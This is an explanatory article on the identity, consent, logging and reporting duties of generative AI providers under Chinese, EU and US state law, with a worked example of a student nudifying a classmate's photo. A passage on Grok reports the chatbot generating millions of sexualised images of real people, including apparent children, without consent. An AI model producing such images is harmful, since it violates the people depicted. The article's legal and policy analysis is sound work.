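# Identity, consent, logging and reporting duties of generative AI providers

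## The four duties and the stages at which they apply

Generative AI is software that produces text, pictures, sound or video on request. China, the European Union and some US states now regulate the companies that offer it, and four of the duties concern the people who use the software or appear in its output. A company may have to verify who its users are, or at least how old they are. It may also have to obtain consent from people whose data, face or voice goes into the system, log what users do with it, or report illegal material to an authority.

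Most of this law is recent. China's rules on "deep synthesis", its term for generating or editing media with AI, took effect in January 2023. The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. In the United States, states have passed laws while Congress has mostly not acted. Jones and Wirz's *AI chatbot regulatory developments* lists fifteen states that have enacted chatbot laws.

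### Models, providers and the people around them

A generative model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the model, which means feeding in examples (text, photographs, recordings) and adjusting the numbers repeatedly until the output resembles the examples. The model can then turn a request, called a prompt, into new content. A prompt can include a photograph as well as text, which matters a good deal for consent because a model can redraw a person who appeared nowhere in its training data.

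The provider is the company or person that develops a generative AI system or offers it to others under its own name. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) treat firms that offer a model only through a programming interface as providers. They exempt institutes and companies that develop or use such models without offering them to the mainland Chinese public.

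The user is whoever writes the prompt. EU law adds a narrower category, the deployer. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in private, non-professional use (European Commission, *Article 3*). The definition covers an advertising agency that makes pictures for a client, but not a student who makes pictures at home for fun.

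The depicted person is the person whose face, body or voice appears in the output. Most problems with consent arise because this person may have no account with the provider and may never have heard of it.

How much a provider can do about any of this depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the company's servers, and every request passes through them. Users download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) examined this difference under German criminal law. Their team of computer scientists, legal scholars and public prosecutors varied the features of a single scenario, in which a user generates child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

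In Mojica-Hanke and colleagues' baseline case, the user downloads the model. The provider cannot see or store the requests, and the only safeguards it provides are those it built in before release. If the provider hosts the model instead, it can watch for misuse, update its filters or shut the service down. But if it discovers illegal images on its servers, it must block or remove them without delay or risk liability itself. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that the safeguards in a downloaded model must be state of the art when the user downloads it. For a hosted model, the safeguards must meet that standard at each request.

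The duties to verify, log and report depend on the provider being able to observe its users, so they suit hosted services but mostly do not reach models that people run on their own machines.

### Before anyone opens an account

The provider first collects training data, then trains the model and releases it. A user opens an account, sends a prompt and receives a picture. The picture circulates, and eventually somebody deletes it or the records of how it was made.

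Consent is the main duty while the provider is collecting training data, because there are no users yet to verify or report. China's Interim Measures require training data to come from lawful sources. If the data include personal information, the provider needs the person's consent or another ground that Chinese law recognises. A weak record-keeping duty also applies, since inspectors may ask where the training data came from and a provider without records would struggle to answer.

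A provider can make some of the later duties less pressing during training. If a model reliably refuses to make an abusive image, its provider has less need to know who asked for it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, mentions data cleaning and refusal training (training a model to decline certain requests) among the possible safeguards against such images.

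The EU's new ban applies at release. A provider may not put a system on the market if its purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system with another purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. At the same stage, the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) call for a security assessment of tools that generate or edit faces and voices, and require app stores to check that the assessment exists.

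### A classmate's photo

Suppose a nineteen-year-old student opens an account with a hosted image service, uploads a photo of a classmate of the same age and asks for an altered version. He might want to see her as an astronaut, or he might want to see her undressed. The second request is common enough to have its own class of product, the nudification app. Such apps work from an ordinary photo of a clothed person and require no technical expertise, and children use them too, according to The 19th's *Minnesota passes the nation’s first ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* describes a real and worse case, a federal lawsuit alleging that boys at a Pennsylvania private school generated hundreds of explicit images of at least 59 girls. The defendants include several unnamed AI companies.

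**Opening the account.** In China the service would have to verify the student's real identity, for instance through his mobile number or identity card number. The central government's deep synthesis rules also forbid a provider to let unverified users publish through its service. This protects the classmate mainly afterwards, by making the student traceable if she finds the picture. The check may also deter him, but it does not itself prevent him from making the picture.

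Checking a user's age is different from checking his identity, although people often confuse the two. An identity document usually reveals age, but a provider can establish age without learning a name. New York's new chatbot law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires an operator to offer more than one method of age assurance. At least one must either work without government identification or leave the user anonymous to the operator. A user's own word counts only if he says he is a minor. These rules about methods apply by default until the state's regulations on age assurance take effect. Whatever the method, the operator must delete the age data immediately after the attempt to determine the user's age, unless another law requires it to keep them. An age check of this kind protects young users from the product but does very little for other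 people, such as a classmate in a photo.

**Sending the prompt.** The classmate's consent matters at this stage. Even if she allowed a photo-sharing site to use her pictures for training AI years ago, she did not thereby agree to this picture. For intimate images, the EU regulation explicitly requires the depicted person's consent "for that generation or manipulation". The AI Act treats the photo that the student uploads as input data rather than training data, so a provider could have consent for everything in its training set and still produce the picture without hers.

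A provider can also be required to ask for consent without having to check that it was given. China's deep synthesis rules require a provider that offers face or voice editing to prompt its users to notify the person concerned and obtain her consent. An on-screen notice would satisfy the rule as written, even if the user clicks past it and never contacts her. To check consent, the provider would need something from the person herself. The EU regulation comes closer to requiring this for systems intended to make intimate images, whose safeguards should enable "the reliable collection and demonstration of consent". Other image services should have safeguards that prevent non-consensual images from being made.

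Of the four duties, consent benefits the classmate most directly, and if it works, it does so before the harm occurs. If she were fifteen, her consent would not matter, because the EU's separate ban on systems that generate CSAM has no exception for the child's agreement.

**Keeping a record.** A log of this episode might hold the student's account details, the time, his prompt, the uploaded photo and the result, or only some of these. China's deep synthesis rules require providers to review users' inputs and the resulting outputs, and to store network logs. The central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) require providers to keep the logs for at least six months, but only when a user asks for output without a visible AI label.

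A log could help the classmate prove which account made the picture, or clear a student she wrongly suspects. But a full log also contains a second copy of the image that harmed her, and it stores every other user's requests, including those of people who only asked for a picture of an astronaut.

Whether a provider keeps a record is a separate question from who else may see it. China's Interim Measures forbid providers from unlawfully retaining or sharing identifiable usage records, but require them to give inspectors data and technical support. American bills tend to focus more on commercial use of the records. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts state and federal provisions, many of them still proposals, and includes rules ranging from data minimisation to outright bans on selling chat logs.

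**Telling the authorities.** In China, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, adjust the model and report to the relevant departments. If it finds a user engaged in illegal activity, it must also act against the user, store the records and report. How much a report helps the classmate depends on what the authority then does, though it may also protect the next person whose photo the student uploads. None of this happens unless the provider notices the content or activity. Under the EU regulation, a provider in control of its system could adopt methods for reporting misuse as a safeguard, within privacy law.

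"Reporting" can also mean something much milder, a yearly account of how a service operates rather than a file on a particular student. California's companion chatbot law requires such annual reports from July 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert.

**Circulation and deletion.** Once the picture reaches a group chat, the image service may have lost all control over it, but a label can travel with the file. China requires hidden metadata with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. EU rules have required machine-readable marks on AI output since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Neither label has to name the student, but if the provider has stored the Chinese reference number with his account, the label and the log together identify him.

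At this stage, American law applies to the platforms that host the picture. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* explains that since May 2026 the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act has required covered platforms to run a notice-and-removal process for non-consensual intimate images. The classmate will want every copy of the picture deleted. She may also want the provider to keep the log until someone has used it as evidence, which conflicts with deleting every copy if the log contains the picture.

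### The duties side by side

The column for US states lists individual states where possible, because no single rule applies in all of them. Federal duties apply in addition to state duties.

| Duty | China | European Union | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | Real identity, by phone or ID number | No general identity check | Age, in New York |
| Obtain consent | For training data (or another legal ground); a prompt to users for faces and voices | Explicit, for each intimate image | Minnesota bans the tool instead |
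| Log | Network logs, in one case for six months | Misuse tracking as a possible safeguard | New York limits on keeping age data |
| Report | Illegal content and illegal use | Misuse reporting as a possible safeguard | Annual reports in California |

According to *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), Minnesota's law prohibits access to nudification technology, except for tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill, and makes the company liable to the injured party. Masnick (2026), in a Techdirt post filed under *nudification*, objects that the law applies even to consensual images and doubts that it can survive a free-speech challenge. A federal appeals court is now reviewing the law, according to *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026).

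Behind the table lie four positions on what a provider owes to whom.

The argument for traceable users is that somebody should be able to connect any harmful output to a real person. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* quotes a commentary by Zhang Zhen, an engineer at China's national computer emergency response centre, who writes of AI that is "auditable, supervised, and traceable". The argument depends on whether a verified account leads to the person who typed the prompt.

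The EU mostly regulates whether providers' products are safe and their data lawful, rather than requiring providers to identify users. This approach relies heavily on safeguards, which have to work even when people try to get around them.

*Duties limited to particular harms.* US states have mostly legislated on harms to children and on sexual images, and these laws don't cover other harms. CBS News' *Minnesota Gov. Walz signs first-of-its-kind law* reports that Governor Tim Walz spoke of "fake, non-consensual intimate images" and of protecting children and families when he signed Minnesota's law. New York's law bars twelve categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that California now requires chatbot developers to assess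 risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

*Anonymous use.* People should be able to ask a general-purpose tool questions without giving their names, as they can read a book without registering, and a provider should keep as little information about them as it can. New York's anonymity option allows some of this. Those who hold the position in full must also accept that some people who make abusive images will be harder to find.

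## China: every user traceable to a real person

China, by contrast, requires anyone publishing through a generative AI service to have an account traceable to a real person or a registered organisation. Providers must mark the output and keep logs so that a picture or recording can later be traced to the account that made it. The government has introduced these rules in stages since January 2023, and in September 2026 the highest court added guidelines on who is liable when the output harms someone.

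### The argument for tracing users

In January 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published a first draft of its rules on deep synthesis, with a note explaining its reasons. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) reproduces the note in Chinese below a translation of the draft. The regulator called cyberspace the "shared home" of hundreds of millions of people and wrote that some of them were using deep synthesis to spread illegal material, damage other people's reputations and commit fraud by impersonating others. In its view this hurt ordinary people and could even endanger national security and social stability. It also cited a Communist Party plan for 2020 to 2025 that called for rules on deepfakes.

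The Chinese regulator treats everything on this list as a single problem of keeping order in a shared space, and its remedy in each case is to make users answerable for what they produce. A European lawyer would probably split the list, leaving fraud to the police and treating some of the rest as a question of free speech.

Suppose a fraudster clones a man's voice and sends his mother a voice message asking for money. A hidden mark in the file identifies the service that made it, the service's log identifies the account, and the registration identifies the account holder. If people know this, some will not try. But the mark disappears if someone re-records the message, the provider may have kept too little, and the account holder may not be the person who typed the request. Critics of surveillance add that the same steps can be used to identify a satirist just as reliably.

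Article 13 of the draft required providers to mark content and keep logs so that they could identify and trace whatever users published. The final version dropped this stated aim but kept the marks and the logs. Its article on content review also added duties to store logs and report to the authorities.

Officials have since put more weight on people's rights over their own face, voice and reputation, which Chinese law groups as personality rights. In *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV News, Si Yanli of the Supreme People's Court said that face-swapping tools can "harvest" anyone's likeness, including ordinary people's, and that a convincing copy of a voice costs a few yuan. She also mentioned a trade in "one-click undress" software, which Chinese media had recently exposed.

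Cheap forgery strengthens the case for traceability, because victims have to spend a lot to investigate people who spent almost nothing. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), published in the court's newspaper, People's Court Daily, reports that victims struggle to gather evidence, lack complaint channels and face high legal costs. A verified account may at least identify a defendant, though it doesn't solve all of these problems.

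### The Deep Synthesis Provisions, article by article

The Provisions took effect on 10 January 2023. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, issued them jointly with the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police (*互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*, 2022). The Chinese central government's definition of deep synthesis covers not only deepfakes but also chatbots, text-to-speech, image restoration and virtual scenes. A provider can be an individual or a company. A firm that supplies the technology behind someone else's service is a "technical supporter". It shares the provider's duties on training data and consent, but the provider is responsible for checking identities.

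**Article 9** contains the identity check. The draft left the method open, while the final version lists phone numbers, identity card numbers, the code that the state assigns to a registered organisation, and the state's public online identity verification service. A company that checks a phone or identity card number collects the number itself. The state service can in principle confirm that a real person holds the account without passing on the identity number, so the company would learn less and the state would hold the link between the person and the account. Article 9 does not require providers to use this service.

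Article 9 expressly bars providers only from letting unverified users publish. It does not expressly bar them from letting an unverified user generate and save a picture, although the general duty to verify users suggests that they should not. This matters in the case of the student and his classmate, because the student could do all his damage by sending a saved file to a group chat run by another company. Article 9 also does not require the provider to confirm that the person typing is the person who registered, so a phone number identifies only the subscriber, who may be the student's father.

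**Article 10** requires the provider to review inputs and outputs, store network logs and build a library of features for recognising "illegal and negative" content. If the provider finds such content, it must deal with it, keep records and promptly report to the telecommunications department or another competent authority. It must also act against the user, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account.

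Because the article lists "negative" alongside "illegal", the duty to report appears to extend to material that breaks no law. Article 10 sets no minimum level of seriousness for reporting, no period for keeping the logs and no list of what they must contain. It also doesn't require the provider to tell the depicted person, so a provider could discover the classmate's picture, remove it and report it to the authorities without her learning that it existed.

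Under **Article 11**, a provider that discovers someone using its service to produce, reproduce, publish or transmit false information must take steps to dispel the rumour, store the records and report to the internet authorities. Because the list includes "produce", the article on its face covers a false story that a user wrote and never posted. The Provisions do not define falsehood, and Article 11 makes no exception for satire or honest mistakes. The draft of Article 6, which tells users what they may not make, banned false information in general. The final text bans only fake news and whatever other laws already prohibit, but the regulator kept the broader duty on providers in Article 11.

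Article 14, which requires the consent prompt for face and voice editing, matters most to the person depicted. That person must give separate consent, agreeing to this one use rather than to a bundle of terms. The draft covered only "significant" editing functions, but the final version dropped that qualification.

Because the duty to get consent falls on the user, the provider need not keep evidence of consent or refuse users who have none. The identity check could have helped here if it recorded what the account holder looked like, since the provider could then let people edit their own faces freely and ask questions when they edited anyone else's. The Provisions do not require this, and it would mean collecting images of a great many people's faces.

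Article 14 has a second gap: it covers only "editing", whereas Article 15, on security assessments, covers "generating or editing". A user who types a singer's name and receives her likeness, without uploading a photograph, arguably never triggers the consent prompt.

Article 16 connects the file with the account by requiring the provider to add marks that don't interfere with use and to store log information as other laws require. Article 17 requires visible labels on content that might mislead the public, such as swapped faces and imitated voices, and Article 18 forbids anyone to delete, alter or conceal either kind of mark. The provider's records contain the link to a person, and Article 21 requires the provider to support inspectors with data. Article 12 requires a complaints portal for the public, with a published procedure and time limits that the provider sets.

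The draft proposed fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for many breaches. The final text refers instead to the penalties in other laws, with heavier punishment if the consequences are serious. If the authorities find a larger security risk, they may also require a provider to stop registering new users.

One of the regulations the Provisions are based on is being revised. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (2026) released new draft Measures for internet information services for a second round of comments, which closed on 2 August. The draft would have the state monitor and deal with unlawful uses of such services, inside or outside the country, that harm China's security or its citizens' rights.

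### Training data, prompts and labels

The Interim Measures on generative AI followed on 15 August 2023, according to the Cyberspace Administration's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023). Their rules on users' prompts and records ban providers from unlawfully keeping or sharing identifiable usage records, but also require them to store records and report when they catch a user breaking the law. The word "unlawfully" seems to reconcile the two, because a log that another rule requires is lawful. In practice, then, the protection applies mainly to data that a company would like to keep for its own purposes.

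The Supreme People's Court's guidelines of 7 September 2026, published in full in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), explain how judges should treat the use of already public personal information in training data. Under Article 6, a developer who trains on such information within a reasonable scope generally does not infringe anyone's rights, unless the individual has clearly refused. If the use would significantly affect the individual's rights, the developer needs consent as the law provides. Judges should consider how sensitive the information is, the setting in which the person published it and what uses the person could reasonably have expected. A photo that the classmate posted publicly could therefore enter a training set by default, and she would have to know about the training to object.

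Labelling measures have applied since September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025) distinguishes visible labels, which users can clearly perceive, from hidden ones, which providers write into the file's data. The six-month rule for logs comes from these measures and applies only when a user asks for output without the visible label.

That exception follows the logic of traceability, since the state wants a record when viewers lose the warning. But the harm to a depicted person often has little to do with whether viewers know the picture is artificial. A nude image of the classmate humiliates her even when it is labelled "AI-generated". The measures set no minimum period for keeping records of that labelled image, though the logging duties in the Deep Synthesis Provisions still apply to it.

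### Companion chatbots and the emergency contact

The 2023 identity rules serve mainly to trace users after they have done something. The Interim Measures for human-like interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, require personal details partly for the user's own protection. These measures cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these involve such interaction.

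Officials worried about dependence on AI, particularly among the young. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 60 percent had used AI. More than 20 percent said they would rather talk to AI alone than to people. The article also quotes a psychologist, Wang Zhechen, who argues that children and older adults become attached to AI more easily because it is always available, is endlessly patient and never disagrees.

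According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must require users to register lawfully and to supply necessary information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. If a user seems about to harm himself or faces a major loss of property, the provider must intervene and promptly call that contact. To do this, the provider has to follow conversations closely enough to notice the crisis. This reporting duty is unusual because the report goes to someone such as a parent or friend instead of an authority. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's full translation, includes a proviso, missing from Latham & Watkins' table, that requires the provider to protect the user's privacy and personal information while identifying such risks, but leaves the provider to decide how to do both.

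No minor may have a virtual partner or virtual relative. A child under 14 needs a guardian's consent to use other companion services, and the provider also needs a guardian's consent to process the child's personal information. Providers must take "effective measures" to identify minors and switch them to a restricted mode. The Measures do not prescribe a method, but they add to the existing rules, as Latham & Watkins point out, so the identity check in the Deep Synthesis Provisions still applies.

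Providers must also keep network logs as the law requires. Users can copy and delete their chat histories, though this right presumably does not cover logs that another law requires the provider to keep. The Measures prohibit training on sensitive personal information in these conversations unless the user has given separate consent or a law provides otherwise. The restriction does not cover much of what people tell a companion, which is private but not legally sensitive. A provider would have to separate the two in millions of chats.

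If no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a breach, or commits a serious one, faces an order to stop the service and a possible fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the breach endangers life or health and causes harm, the fine rises to 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (roughly $15,000 to $30,000).

Fines of this size can hardly worry the largest companies. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026. Yet Doubao and its rival Qwen shut down their user-built personas around the day the Measures took effect, with ten days' notice. Some users mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives. The regulators' power to halt a service probably influenced the companies more than the fine did.

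The switch did not produce strict age checks everywhere. ByteDance redirected Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app. Under Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July, the platform "may" require age verification. Just Security reports that minors can still register with an adult's identity number or phone.

Chinese scholars have also criticised the Measures. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the central concepts are loosely defined and that it is unclear who must comply. They want separate duties for direct and indirect providers. They also object to using age as the only test of vulnerability, and would add the user's mental condition. That could help depressed adults whom age-based rules miss, but it would also require providers to assess users' mental health and probably record the result.

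### Digital humans and the court's guidelines

The next planned regulation concerns digital virtual humans, the animated figures that read the news, sell goods on livestreams or answer questions at government counters. Li (2026), in *Draft rules to regulate digital human services*, reports that the draft of April 2026 targets fraud, impersonation and harmful content. Its consultation closed on 6 May, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) lists it as still in processing after that date. It was still not final in early August, when Chen (2026), in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, urged the government to bring it into force soon.

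Chen, a competition lawyer at Nankai University, describes a draft that would prohibit anyone from using a particular person's likeness or voice to build a virtual human without that person's agreement, which is a stricter approach to consent than an on-screen prompt. The draft divides responsibility among technical supporters, service providers, service users and the platforms that distribute the result. Between provider and user, whoever operates the virtual human bears final responsibility. Applying that principle requires establishing who operated it, which is again an argument for traceability.

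The Supreme People's Court's guidelines already apply. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* explains that they are judicial policy and create no new law, but set out how courts across the country should apply the Civil Code and other statutes to AI. The default is ordinary fault liability, so an injured person generally has to prove that the defendant was at fault. Zhao notes that a company's safeguards, technical records and response to complaints may all affect the outcome. Providers therefore have a reason to keep logs besides the regulator's requirements.

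Under Article 4 of the guidelines, which concerns replicas, a person infringes someone's rights by using AI to generate a recognisable digital image of them without consent and then using or publishing it. The article does not mention publication for voices, so on a literal reading a person can infringe by using someone's voice as training material without consent and generating a recognisable imitation, even if nobody then uses or publishes it. The courts will have to decide whether the student "uses" a picture by making it for himself and looking at it.

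The voice rule has a precedent in the country's first case on an AI-generated voice, which the Beijing Internet Court decided in April 2024. The court held that recreating a person's identifiable voice without consent can infringe that person's rights, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). The Supreme People's Court has now made this a rule for every court in the country. It also lets close relatives of a dead person sue if an unauthorised replica harms that person's name, likeness or reputation.

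Article 7 covers provider liability. If generated content violates someone's personality rights and that person notifies the provider, the provider must promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping the generation of that content, or it is liable for the damage. A user who deliberately gets the system to produce infringing content is also liable, and the provider may become a co-defendant if it ignores a notice. According to Lv (2026), in *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*, a company that promptly deletes the content after a notice can avoid paying compensation.

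Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, defended the arrangement. CCTV News quotes him as saying that providers cannot foresee every prompt and that, given the volume of output, nobody can require them to predict, review and intercept each infringing result in advance. This is compatible with Article 10 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which requires providers to review inputs and outputs, only because the two serve different purposes. Under Article 10, the provider owes the state a working system of review, and the regulator can act if there is none. The damages it owes the classmate depend mostly on what it did after she complained. A provider could breach Article 10 and still owe her nothing for the days before her notice arrived.

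The court may still make an exception under Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which makes an online service jointly liable if it knew, or should have known, that a user was infringing someone's rights and did nothing. The guidelines contain no separate article on this, but People's Court Daily reports that the court's adjudication committee would not rule out applying Article 1197 to AI companies that ignore obvious infringement. The committee said that companies "cannot take the profit and refuse the responsibility." The maker of an undressing tool would therefore struggle to defend itself by saying that it had not received a notice.

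The notice must contain preliminary evidence and the complainant's real identity. This requirement discourages people from taking down content by pretending to be someone else. But it also means that the classmate has to give her name and some evidence of the picture to the company whose product was used to digitally undress her before that company risks liability under the notice rule.

An injunction may be a faster route for a victim. Liu (2026), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, reports Si Yanli's example of a victim whose face someone has swapped into sexual rumours. If she has evidence, and delay would cause damage that is hard to repair, she can ask a court for an injunction under Article 8. The court can order the user to stop and can also order the online platform or the AI provider to take measures, so an injunction may help her even while the user's name is unknown.

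The guidelines are more lenient toward software that people run themselves. They tell judges to distinguish open-source from closed models when dividing responsibility, because developers differ in how much control they keep. On intellectual property, according to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), courts may find that someone who releases code modules free as open source and has publicly explained their functions and security risks is not liable for infringement.

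## The European Union: safe products and lawful data instead of named users

The EU addresses some of the same harms without requiring providers to identify their users. Its law focuses on whether a provider's system can readily make abusive images and whether the provider had a legal right to use the personal data it collected. Users can stay anonymous to the provider unless another law or the provider's terms require otherwise.

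### The argument for regulating the product

The AI Act borrows much of its vocabulary from product safety law. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes definitions of importers, distributors, recalls and the CE mark, which manufacturers use to declare that a product meets European requirements. European law uses the same terms for toys. A toy maker has to ensure that small parts don't come off in a child's mouth, but it isn't expected to record which children use the toy.

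The same reasoning applies rather well to an image generator. The provider chooses the training data, decides what the model refuses and can test the result before release. If it does this properly, it protects the classmate before the picture is made, and against every user, including one who registered with his father's phone number.

Michael McNamara was one of two members who led the European Parliament's work on the ban on AI nudification apps. When it took effect, he said that victims had been left to seek a remedy after discovering an image, whereas "now we are stopping it at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

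An audit of the Parliament itself provides some evidence for acting earlier. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures and similar material. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women, or about one in six of the women in the chamber. But they found manipulated images that were still online for only eight members, all women. Another 22 appeared on pages that placed a link to a nudification app beside their portrait or biography, and some turned up only in search entries whose content may never have existed.

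Shultz and colleagues argue that the older EU rules fail because they apply only after the harm and rely on victims to find and report the images. The strictest duties also fall on the largest platforms, while most of the material sits on small sites, often outside the EU. The pages with links to an app support their argument, because there may be no image to remove yet and the tool itself needs to be stopped.

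Product regulation offers victims little once a safeguard has failed. Europe approves cars before sale, but it also licenses drivers, because someone can drive a safe car at a pedestrian. The AI Act has no equivalent licence for users of AI systems.

### Users in the text of the AI Act

The AI Act contains no general duty to identify the people who use generative AI. Article 1 lists what the Act regulates: the marketing and use of AI systems, prohibited practices, high-risk systems, transparency, general-purpose models, monitoring and enforcement, and support for innovation. None of the rules under these headings requires an image service or chatbot to check its customers' names.

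Private users hardly appear in the Act. They are not deployers, and Article 2(10) confirms that deployers' obligations do not apply to individuals engaged in "purely personal non-professional activity". The Act therefore imposes no duties on a student using AI at home and does not require the provider to find out who he is.

Where the Act deals with identifying people, it mostly treats this as a danger. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. It also bars the police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a short list of purposes, such as finding an abducted person. Even then, they normally need permission from a court or independent authority.

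Other EU laws take a similar approach. Under Article 11 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation need not collect extra information to identify someone solely to comply with the GDPR. The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, requires platforms to protect children, but Article 28(3) does not oblige them to process additional personal data to work out who is a child, as a Commission draft, *Article 28 DSA Guidelines for Public Consultation*, acknowledges. The same law does require online marketplaces to collect and check traders' identities, so the EU does not object to identity checks in principle, but it has not extended them to everyone who writes a prompt.

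A provider can still ask for a name if it has a lawful reason. Member states could also require names for particular purposes, within the limits of EU law.

### Grok and the origin of the ban

Nudification apps had circulated for years before the EU banned them. The greatest public outcry was over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which is also available on his social network X. In early 2026, Grok users made countless sexualised images of people, including children, without their consent, according to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026).

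The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced over eleven days from 29 December 2025. It estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in that period, of which roughly 23,000 appeared to show children. The group counted pictures of people in underwear and swimwear as sexualised, and it had no access to the prompts, so its estimate does not show how many images were nude or made without consent.

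Many users had made these requests publicly, by replying to a woman's photo from their own X accounts. Some accounts were surely pseudonymous, but these users were not deterred by others being able to see their requests.

On 9 January X restricted the tool on its network to paying subscribers, whose payment details make them easier to trace. Five days later it announced technical blocks to stop all users, including subscribers, from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X evidently did not think traceable accounts were enough, although it was under heavy public pressure by then. The two steps came too close together to tell what either achieved alone.

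Members of the European Parliament pressed to add the ban to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill meant to simplify the AI Act and postpone parts of it. The resulting law, which included the ban, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and companies had until 2 December to adapt their systems.

### What the ban covers

Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices that the EU considers unacceptable, such as social scoring. The Omnibus added points (ba), on intimate material made without consent, and (bb), on child sexual abuse material.

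Point (ba) covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or depict that person in sexually explicit activities. An imitation of the classmate's voice in a sexual scene therefore falls within it. A crude cartoon of her does not, because it is not realistic, and neither does a nude of a woman who doesn't exist. The point also does not cover non-sexual misuse of a face or voice, such as putting the classmate in a fake arrest photo or cloning a man's voice to defraud his mother, though a system that does these things may break other laws. China's consent prompt, by contrast, covers face and voice editing of any kind.

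Article 5 does not define "intimate parts". Many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis, which a narrow reading of the term would not cover. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* reports a different objection from digital violence researcher Silvia Semenzin, who says that some Muslim women may experience an AI image of themselves without a hijab as a serious violation, even if it is not sexually explicit. A definition wide enough to cover every such case would be hard for a provider to turn into a filter, because whether a picture is humiliating would depend on the woman it shows.

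The ban does not apply if the depicted person consented, but the consent must have five qualities:

- Freely given: the classmate had a real choice. If a boyfriend threatens to leave her unless she agrees, she arguably had none.
- Specific: she agreed to this use of her likeness. General permission to "edit my photos" is too broad.
- Informed: she knew what the system would do with her picture.
- Unambiguous: she did something that clearly signals agreement, which silence does not.
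- Explicit: she expressly stated her agreement. Nobody may infer it from the fact that she sent him the photo.

The first four come from the GDPR's ordinary definition of consent, and the GDPR adds the fifth when someone relies on consent to process particularly sensitive data. So lawmakers chose the strictest form of consent that European data law already had. That choice doesn't settle whether a provider can ever establish that a woman who doesn't use its service gave such consent.

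Point (bb) does not require an identifiable person, so it covers a realistic image of an invented child. Its only exception applies where national law recognises a defence for people who have a right to handle such material. Koever gives law enforcement authorities as an example.

### When a provider is liable

Paragraph 1a sets out when a provider breaches either ban by putting a system on the market. The simpler case is a system intended to make the prohibited material. Under Article 3, the provider's advertising, instructions and technical documents all count as evidence of a system's intended purpose. Advertising that an app can "undress anyone" is therefore evidence that it is intended to make prohibited material. A service intended to make intimate pictures of its adult users can be lawful, provided that it works only with the consent of the person shown.

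The ban can also cover a general image tool or chatbot not designed for abuse, if the prohibited material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification. The provider avoids liability by having "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent such material and correct misuse that the provider observes or learns of.

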